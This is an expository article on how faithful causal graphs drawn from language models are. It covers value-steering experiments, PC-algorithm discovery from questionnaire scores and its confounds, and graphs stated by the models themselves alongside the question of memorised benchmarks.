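# Causal graphs drawn from language models: how faithful they are and how to test them

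## What a causal graph drawn from a language model can be faithful to

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Epidemiologists and economists use such graphs to work out what a treatment or policy would do. Researchers now also draw them from large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Some want to know what else will change when they adjust a model. Others want a map of how the model computes an answer. Still others use the model as a source of knowledge about the world and ask it to write down what causes what. A graph that serves one of these purposes well may fail at another.

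In a value graph, the variables are a model's value scores, which measure how far its answers favour values such as achievement or security. For example, a small graph might have the variables Power, Achievement, Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and Security, with arrows from Power to Achievement and Universalism, and none to or from Security. If the graph is right, pushing the model towards Power will change its Achievement and Universalism scores but not its Security score. One way to test the graph is to check whether this happens.

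Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, ran an experiment on OpenAI's model GPT-4o that bears on this. They showed the model everyday questions, each with a ready-made reply, and asked it to rate on a six-point scale how similar the reply was to its own thoughts. Human volunteers had rated the same replies and filled in a standard value questionnaire, so the researchers knew which replies appeal to people who prize Power, which to people who prize Security, and so on. The model's score for a value is its mean rating on the matching replies, minus its mean over all items. Han and colleagues then added "You value Power" and a one-sentence definition to the model's standing instructions, scored it again, and did the same for nine other values. These are the changes for five of the ten:

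| Value named in the prompt | Power | Achievement | Universalism | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.55 | +0.49 | −1.10 | +0.47 | −0.86 |
| Achievement | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.67 | +0.29 | −0.07 |
| Universalism | −0.41 | −0.22 | +0.66 | +0.59 | +0.05 |
| Security | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.22 | +0.56 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.24 | +1.08 | +0.11 |

The results support both arrows. With Power in the prompt, Achievement rose and Universalism fell sharply. But Security rose almost as much as Achievement did, and the graph has no arrow from Power to Security. Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 demographic personas, such as "male" or "Hindu", and every one of them raised Security too. Giving this model a profile seems to raise its Security score, so adding an arrow from Power to Security would attribute to Power an effect of the prompt's format.

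In the bottom row, steering towards Benevolence, meaning care for the people one is close to, barely changed the Benevolence score but changed the Security score by more than a point. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of Benevolence. A simpler explanation is that the model's Benevolence score was already high before steering (0.53 to 0.79, depending on the version), which may have left little room for it to rise.

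### What a model's values are

In this literature, a model's "values" are patterns in its answers. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the use of psychological tests on language models in *Large language model psychometrics*. They define constructs like values as systematic response patterns, without claiming anything about a psychological state behind them. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) also treats values as behavioural traits that show in generated text. Whether "security" in a model's answers is the same thing as security in a person is an open question, which Ye and colleagues count among the most basic worries about the approach.

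The patterns also depend on the prompt. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) tried six ways of shifting the value rankings of eight models, including direct instructions, personas and scenarios, and found the large models much easier to shift than the small ones. So a value graph describes a model under a range of prompts, and whoever publishes the graph should state that range.

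The names of the values in the table come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person or group. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), he derived ten values from a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries; a later version has 19. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where neighbours such as Power and Achievement have compatible motives and values on opposite sides, such as Power and Universalism, conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) places 20 values 18 degrees apart on the circle and uses the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity, which gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter-turn apart and −1 for opposites.

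The circle allows exceptions. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses it to detect values in text, penalises pairs of opposed values but doesn't forbid them, since a real text can express a tension or a compromise. The circle is also not a causal graph. It has no arrows, and it is based on which values go together in people's questionnaire answers, which doesn't establish how changing one value affects another. GPT-4o's behaviour partly fits the circle. Power sits between Achievement and Security, which gives another possible explanation for the rise in Security under Power. But the circle doesn't explain the jump in Security under Benevolence, because those values lie five to seven steps apart in the 20-value circle, where the expected similarity is zero or negative.

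### Three things a graph can stand for

The small value graph above represents regularities in the model's own behaviour. Researchers can check it by steering the model and scoring its answers again, without looking inside the network. *Causal Graph Guided Steering of LLM Values via Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts graphs of this kind from questionnaire answers.

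A graph can also represent the model's internal computation. Its variables are then states of the network as it processes a text, and its arrows are steps from one state to another. Researchers can test such a graph by changing a state while the model runs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates an internal representation of Texas and answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered selected neurons and shifted the values expressed in a model's output. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple causal model describes a complicated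 one, extends such swaps to whole graphs.

Finally, a graph can be faithful to the outside world, or to the people in it. When a researcher asks a model how human values influence one another, an arrow from understanding to empathy in the resulting graph is a claim about people, and only evidence about people can confirm it.

A graph can be faithful to some of these targets and not others, as addition shows. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. When asked how it reached 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. In a graph of that method, arrows run from the units digits to the last digit of the answer and to the carry, and from the carry and the tens digits to the rest of the answer. This graph correctly describes how people add on paper, and it predicts Claude's answer to every sum that Claude gets right. Those correct answers therefore can't reveal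 that the graph is wrong about Claude's computation. Inside the network, one path approximates the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two then combine.

A graph can also be faithful to a model's behaviour but not to the people the model imitates. In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 0.58 higher on Tradition with a male persona than with a female one. Among the 37,498 human respondents they took from the European Social Survey, men scored 0.11 lower than women. An arrow from gender to Tradition, with a plus sign for men, is therefore correct for the model's role-play but has the wrong sign for the human respondents.

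Papers do not always distinguish between these targets. For example, Kang and colleagues conclude that the "internal value mechanisms" of their models differ from those of humans, although the variables in their graphs are questionnaire scores.

### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model gives a causal graph its exact meaning. The model has a set of variables and an equation for each one, which computes its value from its direct causes and outside factors. In the graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. If no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). The graph contains less information than the equations. For example, it shows that Universalism depends on Power, but not the size or sign of the effect. A missing arrow from one variable to another means that the first has no direct effect on the second.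 Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes, because adding a variable between two others can make a direct effect indirect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as overriding that variable's own equation while leaving all the others unchanged. The effects then travel only forwards along the arrows, to the variable's successors, whereas observing the variable also provides information about its causes.

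To illustrate the difference, suppose a model plays 100 roles and scores either high or low on each of three values in each role.

- Security is high in 50 of the roles.
- Conformity copies Security, except that chance flips it one time in five.
- Tradition also copies Security, with its own independent flip one time in five.

The graph is Conformity ← Security → Tradition. On average, Conformity is high in 50 roles: 40 where Security is high and 10 where it is low. Tradition is high in 32 of those 40 and 2 of those 10, or 68 per cent of the 50. Among the 50 roles with low Conformity, Tradition is high in only 32 per cent. An analyst who had only these scores might well expect steering the model towards Conformity to raise Tradition.

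If we now set Conformity to high in all 100 roles, Security does not change, because no arrow leads to it from Conformity, and so Tradition stays high in 50 roles. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(Tradition high | Conformity high) = 0.68, while P(Tradition high | do(Conformity high)) = 0.50. Setting Security to high instead raises the number of roles with high Conformity from 50 to 80, and does the same for Tradition. *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) repeats an everyday example in which smoking and tooth colour are correlated. Whitening a smoker's teeth does not change the habit, but forcing someone to smoke would discolour their teeth.

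A weak intervention can make a two-way effect look one-way. In Han and colleagues' data, steering Power moved Achievement by 0.49, while steering Achievement moved Power by only 0.18. But the Achievement prompt moved Achievement itself by only 0.19, so the two effects are about equal per point of change in the steered value, and a DAG can include only one of the two arrows. Real asymmetries do occur. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that eliciting spitefulness in a model shifts its reasoning style far more than the reverse.

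### How researchers steer a model

Researchers change a language model's Security score indirectly, by changing something else and measuring the effect on the score, because they can't set the score itself to a chosen number. This is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a soft intervention, which influences a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, an experimenter might raise parolees' incomes with regular cash payments while their other income continues.

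The simplest tool is a role prompt, a few lines of text that give the model a character to play, with a name, a job or a personality type. Han and colleagues' prompt, "You value Power", instead names the value directly. Prompts need no access to the network's internals, but the whole text can affect every score at once, as the personas that raised Security suggest.

Steering changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. In the standard recipe, researchers record the activations for answers that express a value and for answers that do not, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering direction, a vector v. At run time they add a multiple of v to the activation a, giving a + αv, where α sets the strength. Directions for different values overlap, and Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for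 Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, attribute side effects to that overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, adding two units of one also adds one unit along the other. A change in the second value may therefore come from this overlap, whether or not the graph should have an arrow between the two values.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features allow finer control. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope that each component, or feature, has one recognisable meaning, and they steer the model by increasing a single feature's activation. The features have no labels, however, and changing one can still change several values.

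A method can steer a model toward a target value without matching any theory of how values are related, so successful steering on one value is weak evidence about the model's internal structure. Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3.5-9B by how often the steered model picked the answer that expressed the target value. A method built on SAE features raised that rate by 10.0 percentage points, and the similarities among its 20 directions correlated at 0.51 with Schwartz's circle of values. A method that tuned its vector directly for the desired output raised the rate by 9.6 points, but its correlation was 0.11, which chance could explain. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the best correlation fell to 0.33.

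### Two meanings of faithfulness

A graph is faithful, in the ordinary sense, if it matches the mechanism it represents. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* opens with a remark by the philosophers Blanchard and Schaffer that one may ask whether any such representation is "faithful to reality". It pairs this with Gallow's complaint that little work has been done on what someone commits to by endorsing a causal model. For a graph drawn from a language model, the most important commitment is to the graph's predictions about the effects of interventions.

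Statisticians also use "faithfulness" for an assumption about data. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, sets out two conditions. Under the Causal Markov Condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, only the variables it directly or indirectly affects can give further information about it. The Faithfulness Condition is the converse, that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so. Algorithms that infer graphs from scores, such as the PC algorithm that Kang and colleagues used, need both conditions because they use independences between variables to determine the arrows.

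A graph can match the mechanism exactly while the data violate the statistical assumption. Suppose that each point of Power directly adds 0.6 to Achievement but also lowers Benevolence by 1 point, and that each lost point of Benevolence lowers Achievement by 0.6. The two effects cancel, so Power and Achievement look unrelated except among cases with equal Benevolence. The PC algorithm would infer Power → Benevolence ← Achievement from that pattern, which omits the true arrow from Power to Achievement and reverses the one from Benevolence to Achievement.

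Data that satisfy the assumption do not guarantee a matching graph either. In the 100 roles, Conformity and Tradition are independent once Security is fixed. The graph Conformity ← Security → Tradition implies this, but so do the chains Conformity → Security → Tradition and Tradition → Security → Conformity. The PC algorithm cannot distinguish the three, however many scores are observed. Steering can narrow the choice. Setting Conformity high in every role raises the number of roles with high Tradition from 50 to 68 if the graph is Conformity → Security → Tradition, but leaves it at 50 under either of the other graphs.

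## Building a value graph from questionnaire answers

Kang and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two small chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama3-8B-IT, under 2,525 settings each. They then ran a standard algorithm on the scores to infer a graph of which values affect which. The procedure requires no theory of values, and anyone who can run the models can repeat it. How far the graph's arrows can be read as causal depends mostly on what the settings do to the model.

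### From answers to records

The questions come from ValueBench, a benchmark that gives language models psychological questionnaires. Kang and colleagues kept the 17 values with more than 20 questions each. These include values in the ordinary sense, such as Achievement, Empathy and Religious, as well as some that are closer to traits or conditions, such as Resilience, Social Cynicism and Anxiety Disorder.

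Each prompt contains a single question, for example "Should I hang around doing nothing?". The model writes a short thought and then answers yes or no. An answer scores +1 if it favours the value, −1 if it goes against it and 0 if the model is unsure. The value score is the average of these answer scores, so four favourable answers, one unfavourable and one unsure give (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

A setting combines a role with an SAE feature. The researchers used an empty role and 100 roles with a name, a gender, a job and a Myers-Briggs personality type, such as Molly Lopez, a female energy manager of type ESTP. They picked the 25 SAE features that responded most strongly to the words "your values" in the prompt, and amplified them one at a time by a factor of 100. This gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 records, each a row of 17 scores.

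The scores are rough. Kang and colleagues reserved 30 per cent of each value's questions for later tests, and for each record drew 40 per cent of the rest. A value with 21 questions therefore has about six of them in each record, and changing one answer from no to yes can move the score by a third of a point.

### How the PC algorithm draws the graph

The Peter-Clark (PC) algorithm takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. It links every pair of variables and then deletes the links that the data don't require. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, work through a case with four variables, which can stand here for four of the 17 values. Suppose that Empathy and Breadth of Interest each raise Understanding, that Understanding lowers Social Cynicism, and that there are no other effects. The algorithm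 has to recover this from the scores alone:

1. Link every pair, which makes six links.
2. Delete the link between any two values that are independent. Empathy and Breadth of Interest are, so five links remain.
3. Delete the link between any two values that become independent once a third is held fixed. Empathy and Social Cynicism are correlated overall, but not among records with the same Understanding score. The same goes for Breadth of Interest and Social Cynicism. Three links remain, all of them to Understanding. In a larger graph the algorithm goes on to hold two values fixed, then three, and so on.
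4. Look for colliders, variables at which two arrows meet. Empathy and Breadth of Interest both link to Understanding but not to each other, and they were independent without holding Understanding fixed. If Understanding caused either of them, they would have been correlated. Both arrows must therefore point into Understanding.
5. Orient what is left without creating new colliders. An arrow from Social Cynicism into Understanding would make a collider with the arrow from Empathy, and then Empathy and Social Cynicism would have been independent in step 2. So the arrow runs from Understanding to Social Cynicism.

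For linear relationships, "holding fixed" means computing a partial correlation. Write r(E,U) for the correlation between Empathy and Understanding, and use S for Social Cynicism. The correlation between Empathy and Social Cynicism with Understanding held fixed is

[r(E,S) − r(E,U) × r(U,S)] / √[(1 − r(E,U)²)(1 − r(U,S)²)].

If r(E,U) is 0.6, r(U,S) is −0.5 and r(E,S) is −0.3, the numerator is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and the link goes.

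Real correlations are never exactly zero, so the algorithm needs a cut-off. Kang and colleagues chose the 0.05 level, which means the algorithm keeps a link if chance alone would produce a correlation that large less than one time in 20. With 2,525 independent records, the usual test puts the cut-off at about 1.96/√2,525, or 0.04, which is a very weak correlation. There are also 136 pairs among 17 values, so even if no two values were related, about seven links would survive step 2 by chance. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, pass on a recommendation to lower the significance level as the sample grows.

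Mistakes also spread, because each deletion affects which tests come next. In the original algorithm, the result can depend on the order of the columns in the data file. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the standard fix, Stable-PC, which updates the links only at the end of each round. Kang and colleagues don't say which variant or independence test they used.

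### Why several graphs fit the same data

Without Breadth of Interest in the data, the algorithm would find no collider in the example and could not orient anything. It would be left with the same three candidates as for Conformity, Security and Tradition, two chains and a fork, here with Understanding in the middle. Bayes' rule explains the tie:

P(E) P(U|E) P(S|U) = P(U) P(E|U) P(S|U) = P(S) P(U|S) P(E|U).

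Each product describes one of the three graphs, and all three products give every combination of scores the same probability.

Two acyclic graphs imply the same independences if they have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked variables. The PC algorithm therefore returns both arrows and undirected lines, where an undirected line marks a link whose direction the data don't determine. In the worst case, the graph links every pair of values and so has no such colliders. Any ordering of the 17 values from first cause to last effect then fits equally well, and there are about 356 trillion orderings.

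Kang and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with undirected lines. They simplified the graphs they printed by transitive reduction, which deletes an arrow wherever a longer path already connects the same two values. If A affects C both directly and through B, the figure shows only A → B → C. Readers can use the figures to look up a value's successors, but a missing arrow doesn't rule out a direct effect.

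### Settings that move many values at once

The PC algorithm assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of two or more of the variables. Here the roles and features are common causes, but the table of 17 scores leaves them out. Kang and colleagues report that a role prompt changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while an SAE feature changed 4.3 in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama. These averages imply that a typical role changed both values in at least 73 per cent of pairs in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama, while a typical feature changed both in about 5 per cent. Some of those joint changes may be real effects of one value on another, but we can't distinguish them from effects of the role or feature using these counts.

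A made-up case shows how much this can distort the graph. Suppose that no value affects any other. Half of the roles are agreeable, which raises all 17 of their scores by 0.2, and the other half are grumpy, which lowers theirs by 0.2. Within each half, the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.4. Aesthetic and Economic then each have a variance of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20, and their covariance is 0.2² = 0.04, so their correlation is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. This is five times the cut-off, so the algorithm links them.

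Holding other values fixed doesn't bring the correlation below the 0.04 cut-off, because each score is only a rough guide to whether the role is agreeable. Fixing one other value lowers the correlation from 0.2 to 0.17, and fixing all 15 others lowers it to 0.2/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.05. With perfectly estimated correlations, the algorithm would therefore keep all 136 links in a model whose values have no effect on one another. With 2,525 records, some estimates would fall below the cut-off by chance. The algorithm would delete those links more or less at random, and could then find colliders, and so draw arrows, where links are missing. A graph with few links could therefore still have this problem.

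In Kang and colleagues' data, the scores for two values are correlated because the settings change both. Each prompt contains one question, so the model answers the Empathy questions without seeing the Achievement questions or its answers to them. Under a fixed setting, neither score can influence the other. An arrow from Achievement to Empathy can only mean that some disposition behind the Achievement answers affects a disposition behind the Empathy answers. That may be true, but the same scores would appear if each role and feature acted on the two dispositions separately.

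A general style of answering could be another common cause. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and found that a single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in the scores. This component partly reflects how readily a model claims feelings and bodily experiences, and partly a tendency to give socially desirable answers. These are differences between models, whereas Kang and colleagues varied the settings of one model at a time, but a role or a feature might well shift the same tendencies. A feature that only made the model say "yes" more often would raise the score for every value for which most questions count a yes as favourable.

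### The other assumptions

The cut-off of 0.04 is right only if the records are independent, but they pair each of 101 roles with each of 25 features, so many records share a role or a feature. Suppose every role shifts Aesthetic and Economic by unrelated random amounts, and these shifts make up half of each score's variance. With only 101 roles, the two sets of shifts will often correlate by about 0.1 by chance, and all 25 records for each role repeat the same shifts. Nearly half of such unrelated pairs would pass the cut-off, instead of one in 20. The effective sample size would be 101 if all the variation came from the roles, which would raise the cut-off to about 0.20, and 25 if it all came from the features, which would raise it to about 0.40.

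The choice of independence test matters too. The partial correlation test suits normally distributed scores with linear relationships, so it is a poor match for an average of six answers that are each −1, 0 or +1. An analyst could instead sort the scores into classes and count the records in each combination, but Zhu and colleagues warn that the sample this requires grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. With three classes per value, holding six values fixed creates 729 combinations, with an average of about 3.5 records in each.

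Neither test accounts for noise in the scores. In the four-value example, suppose the Understanding score correlates at only 0.8 with the model's true level of Understanding. Its measured correlations with Empathy and Social Cynicism shrink from 0.6 and −0.5 to 0.48 and −0.40, while the correlation between Empathy and Social Cynicism stays at −0.3. The partial correlation between those two is now −0.13 instead of zero, so the algorithm keeps a link between them that doesn't exist. With about six questions behind some scores, such errors are likely.

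The algorithm also assumes there are no cycles, but values may well reinforce each other, as Power and Achievement appeared to do in GPT-4o. Pooling data from different settings can also create a cycle even where no single setting has one. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, give the example of a car whose engine drives the wheels uphill and whose wheels drive the engine downhill. Similarly, a model might derive its political answers from its religious ones when playing a preacher, and do the reverse when playing a campaigner. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) discusses the related problem of "emergent edges", which are links that appear when data from several graphs are mixed and that observation alone can't distinguish from true ones.

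Finally, the faithfulness assumption rules out effects that cancel, which may not hold here. When Kang and colleagues steered a value, some of its successors didn't change. They suggest that the same setting also moved other values, which offset the effect. If such offsetting is common, the algorithm has probably deleted some true links as well.

### Adding the settings to the graph

An obvious remedy is to put the settings into the data. Mooij and colleagues call their version joint causal inference. The analyst adds columns that describe the setting of each record, pools all the records, and runs an ordinary discovery algorithm, constrained so that the measured variables can't affect the settings. In the made-up case above, one column marking each record as agreeable or grumpy would remove all 136 links, because the scores are independent within each half.

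Such columns can also help determine the direction of an edge. Mooij and colleagues ask whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive, using data from before and after some countries banned the games. If playing causes aggression and the two have no common cause, the ban affects aggression only by reducing play. Among pupils who play equally long, those with and without a ban should be equally aggressive. If a hidden trait drives both playing and aggression, the two groups will differ. Pupils who still play for hours despite a ban probably have the trait strongly, so they will be more aggressive than pupils who play as long where the games are legal.

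Kang and colleagues' design meets some of the conditions for this. They chose the settings before the model answered, so the values can't have affected the settings, and they combined every role with every feature, so roles and features are unrelated. Describing the settings correctly is harder. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who gives one group of plants sugar dissolved in water and the other group nothing. An analyst who records only the sugar will conclude that it made the plants grow, when the water did. A role prompt likewise combines a name, a gender, a job and a personality type, and having any persona at all can matter, as it did for GPT-4o's Security score. If the data records only the job, effects that come from the rest of the prompt could be attributed to it.

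A complete description leaves only one record for each combination of role and feature, so there is nothing to compare within a setting. The researchers could repeat every setting several times with fresh questions. But the model would still answer each question separately, so the scores within a setting would be independent and the algorithm would delete every arrow between values. That result would be correct for the scores, but to learn about the dispositions behind them, researchers need settings that act on one value at a time, or a statistical model that treats the scores as noisy measurements of those dispositions.

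Analysts can also leave the settings out and use the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, which does not assume causal sufficiency. It marks hidden common causes with double-headed arrows and undecided cases with open-ended links. FCI would not misreport the correlations created by the agreeable and grumpy roles as effects of one value on another, but its output would be uninformative. Even with perfectly estimated correlations, it would return 136 open-ended links, each compatible with an effect in either direction or a hidden common cause.

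### Interventions with unknown targets

Every role and every feature is an intervention, but nobody knows which values it acts on directly. He and Geng (2016) illustrate this problem with two variables in *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets*. If an experimenter sets x₁ from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, and it still correlates with x₂, then x₁ affects x₂. But if the experimenter doesn't know which variable the intervention acted on directly, the same correlation could mean either that x₁ affects x₂ or that x₂ affects x₁.

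He and Geng ran the PC algorithm on the pooled records of many such interventions. They prove that the algorithm finds the correct links and colliders among variables that no intervention touches, provided that the tests make no errors and a version of the faithfulness assumption holds. Among the touched variables, pooling can create false links and hide true ones. In simulations on a network of 37 variables, with 50 interventions of 100 records each, the results got worse as the number of targets per intervention rose from 2 to 20. Together, Kang and colleagues' roles and features very likely touched all 17 values, so the guarantee probably covers none of their graph.

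Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use changes between settings to infer the causal graph. Suppose that Achievement affects Economic, and that a feature acts directly on Achievement only. The feature changes the distribution of Achievement but not the way Economic depends on Achievement, which counts as one change. A graph that wrongly makes Economic the cause has two changes, because both the distribution of Economic and the way Achievement depends on Economic are different. Perry and colleagues count such changes over all pairs of settings and choose the graph with the fewest. They prove that this method finds the true graph with high probability if there are enough settings and each alters only a few mechanisms.

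By that standard, SAE features that change about four values look more promising than Gemma's role prompts, which change nearly 15. But the proof also requires any hidden common cause to stay constant within a setting. Treating each feature as one setting would break this rule, because each setting would then include 101 different roles. If the role is fixed too, the scores no longer vary together at all, and the method depends on that shared variation. *SCOUT* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the graph may contain cycles. It estimates the graph and the unknown targets together by searching for the combination that makes the data most likely. It too would need several records from each setting, with scores that vary together within it.

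### Which edges persist under resampling

Kang and colleagues published one graph per model, without indicating how certain each arrow is. A common way to check this is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, reruns the algorithm on each one, and counts how often each edge appears. *Robot Pouring* (2025), a study of why a robot spills what it pours, ran the PC algorithm on 1,000 such datasets and called an edge stable if it appeared in more than half of the graphs.

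When the data form a grid of roles and features, resampling single records can make an accidental correlation between role effects look stable, because nearly every new dataset contains all 101 roles and the correlation returns each time. If the analyst resamples whole roles and whole features instead, such a correlation appears in some of the new datasets but not others. He and Geng resampled in this way, drawing 30 of their 50 interventions 100 times. In one simulated dataset, the algorithm had missed three true links that appeared in at least 68 of the 100 new graphs. Adding every link that was absent from the original graph but appeared in more than 20 new graphs cut the average number of wrong or missing links from 6.09 to 4.69.

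An edge that appears in 80 per cent of the resampled graphs may have more or less than an 80 per cent chance of being real, depending on the algorithm and the resampling scheme. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (Kummerfeld and Rix, 2019) cites an early result in which bootstrapped frequencies for one algorithm were generally well calibrated, and another in which the bootstrap biased a common scoring rule towards graphs with too many links. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) extends the 2019 simulations to more algorithms, graph types and tuning parameters.

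Resampling can expose links that depend on a few unusual roles or a borderline test, but it can't expose an omitted common cause, because every new dataset contains the same cause. For example, Aesthetic and Economic would correlate at about 0.2 in almost any new sample of agreeable and grumpy roles.

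## Asking the model to state the graph

Researchers can ask a language model to write down a causal graph, so they don't have to infer one from thousands of scores. This takes a single prompt, and the model can give a reason for each arrow. But the arrows may reflect knowledge of the subject, a published graph that the model memorised, or the wording of the prompt. If the graph describes the model itself, it is also unclear whether the model can accurately report what drives its answers.

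### Eliciting the edges

Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a graph to compare with the ones they had inferred. In the prompt, they listed the 17 values by name and asked for a causal graph of "human values" based on theories like Schwartz's and on common sense. They asked for as many relevant relationships as possible, each written as a pair with the cause first, followed by a short explanation. They also gave four example edges: Understanding → Empathy, Resilience → Positive coping, Anxiety Disorder → Uncertainty Avoidance, and Social Cynicism → Social Complexity.

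The examples use the real variables, so if these four edges appear in the answer, GPT-4o may have copied them. The fourth example also contradicts its own explanation, that cynicism might arise from seeing social structures as complex and untrustworthy. Examples from an unrelated subject would show the format without suggesting answers.

Kang and colleagues gave the same prompt to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, the two models they tested. The resulting graphs predicted the effects of steering no better than the inferred ones, and the researchers conclude that the models have no superior understanding of their own values. But the prompt asks about human values, so it doesn't test the models' self-knowledge. A better question would be "Suppose your answers shifted towards Achievement. Which of your other answers would change?"

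Researchers can also ask about one pair of variables at a time, but this tends to produce too many arrows. If Empathy affects Social Cynicism only through Understanding, "yes" is a correct answer to "Does Empathy affect Social Cynicism?", but the graph shouldn't have an arrow directly from one to the other. The separate answers can also form a cycle. A breadth-first procedure needs fewer prompts. Researchers start with the variables that nothing else in the list causes, ask for the direct effects of each, and then ask the same about those effects.

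A model's answer can vary each time it is asked, so researchers usually repeat the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) asks for the whole list five times and keeps only the directions that appear every time. An edge that the model gives 90 per cent of the time passes this test with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and one that it gives half the time passes with probability 3 per cent. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks about each ordered pair ten times and requires seven matching answers. This raises the two probabilities to 99 per cent and 17 per cent. For 17 values, it would take 2,720 answers.

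Repeating a prompt doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time or that the prompt causes. To find those, researchers need to vary the wording, the order of the variables and the model. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) reports that the output is highly sensitive to the model, the prompt, the variable descriptions and any data supplied, and that performance often collapses suddenly as graphs grow.

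Describing the variables can make the model's stated graph much more accurate. On a six-variable graph about filtering milk, Batool and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.07 when given only the variable names and 0.72 when also given descriptions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of stated edges that are correct) and recall (the share of correct edges that the model states).

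### Knowledge or memory

To test how well models state graphs about the world, researchers compare their answers with graphs drawn by experts. Many of these graphs have been public for decades. The Asia network, a small medical example from 1988, links smoking and a visit to Asia to lung diseases and their symptoms. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) includes a recall test in which OpenAI's gpt-5-nano received only the name of a network and had to list its edges. It reproduced Asia almost perfectly, leaving out one auxiliary variable, but recalled little or nothing of the other four networks tested. A high score on Asia is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

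Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues tested recall in more detail in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). When given only a dataset's name and asked to list its variables, the model scored an F1 of 0.75 on Asia and 1.00 on Alarm, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients. When given the variables as well and asked to list the edges, it scored 1.00 on Asia but 0.49 on Alarm. The variable names are better evidence of memorisation than the edges, because anyone who knows some medicine would draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer but would be unlikely to guess which 37 variables the designers of Alarm chose.

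The researchers then collected four expert graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. On the Alzheimer's graph, the breadth-first procedure scored 0.54, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but the Alzheimer's graph may also be harder. It contains the edges that at least two of five experts drew, and the experts disagreed a good deal.

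In the recall test, the model scored zero on the edges of the Alzheimer's graph even with the full list of variables. The breadth-first procedure found about half of those edges, so the model must contain some information about them. The zero score may reflect how the model responds when asked to complete a dataset it doesn't recognise.

Renaming the variables is another common test. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced them with the names of animals, colours or atoms. The F1 of one LLM-based method, Causal Disco, fell from 0.86 to 0.46 on Asia and from 0.92 to 0.25 on Hepar2, a network about liver disease. Another method, LLM-CD, fell from 0.94 to 0.62 on Asia but hardly changed on Hepar2, where it had scored only 0.18 with the original names. A fall shows that a method relies on the names, but it doesn't show memorisation,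 because renaming smoking "otter" also prevents the model from using general knowledge about smoking.

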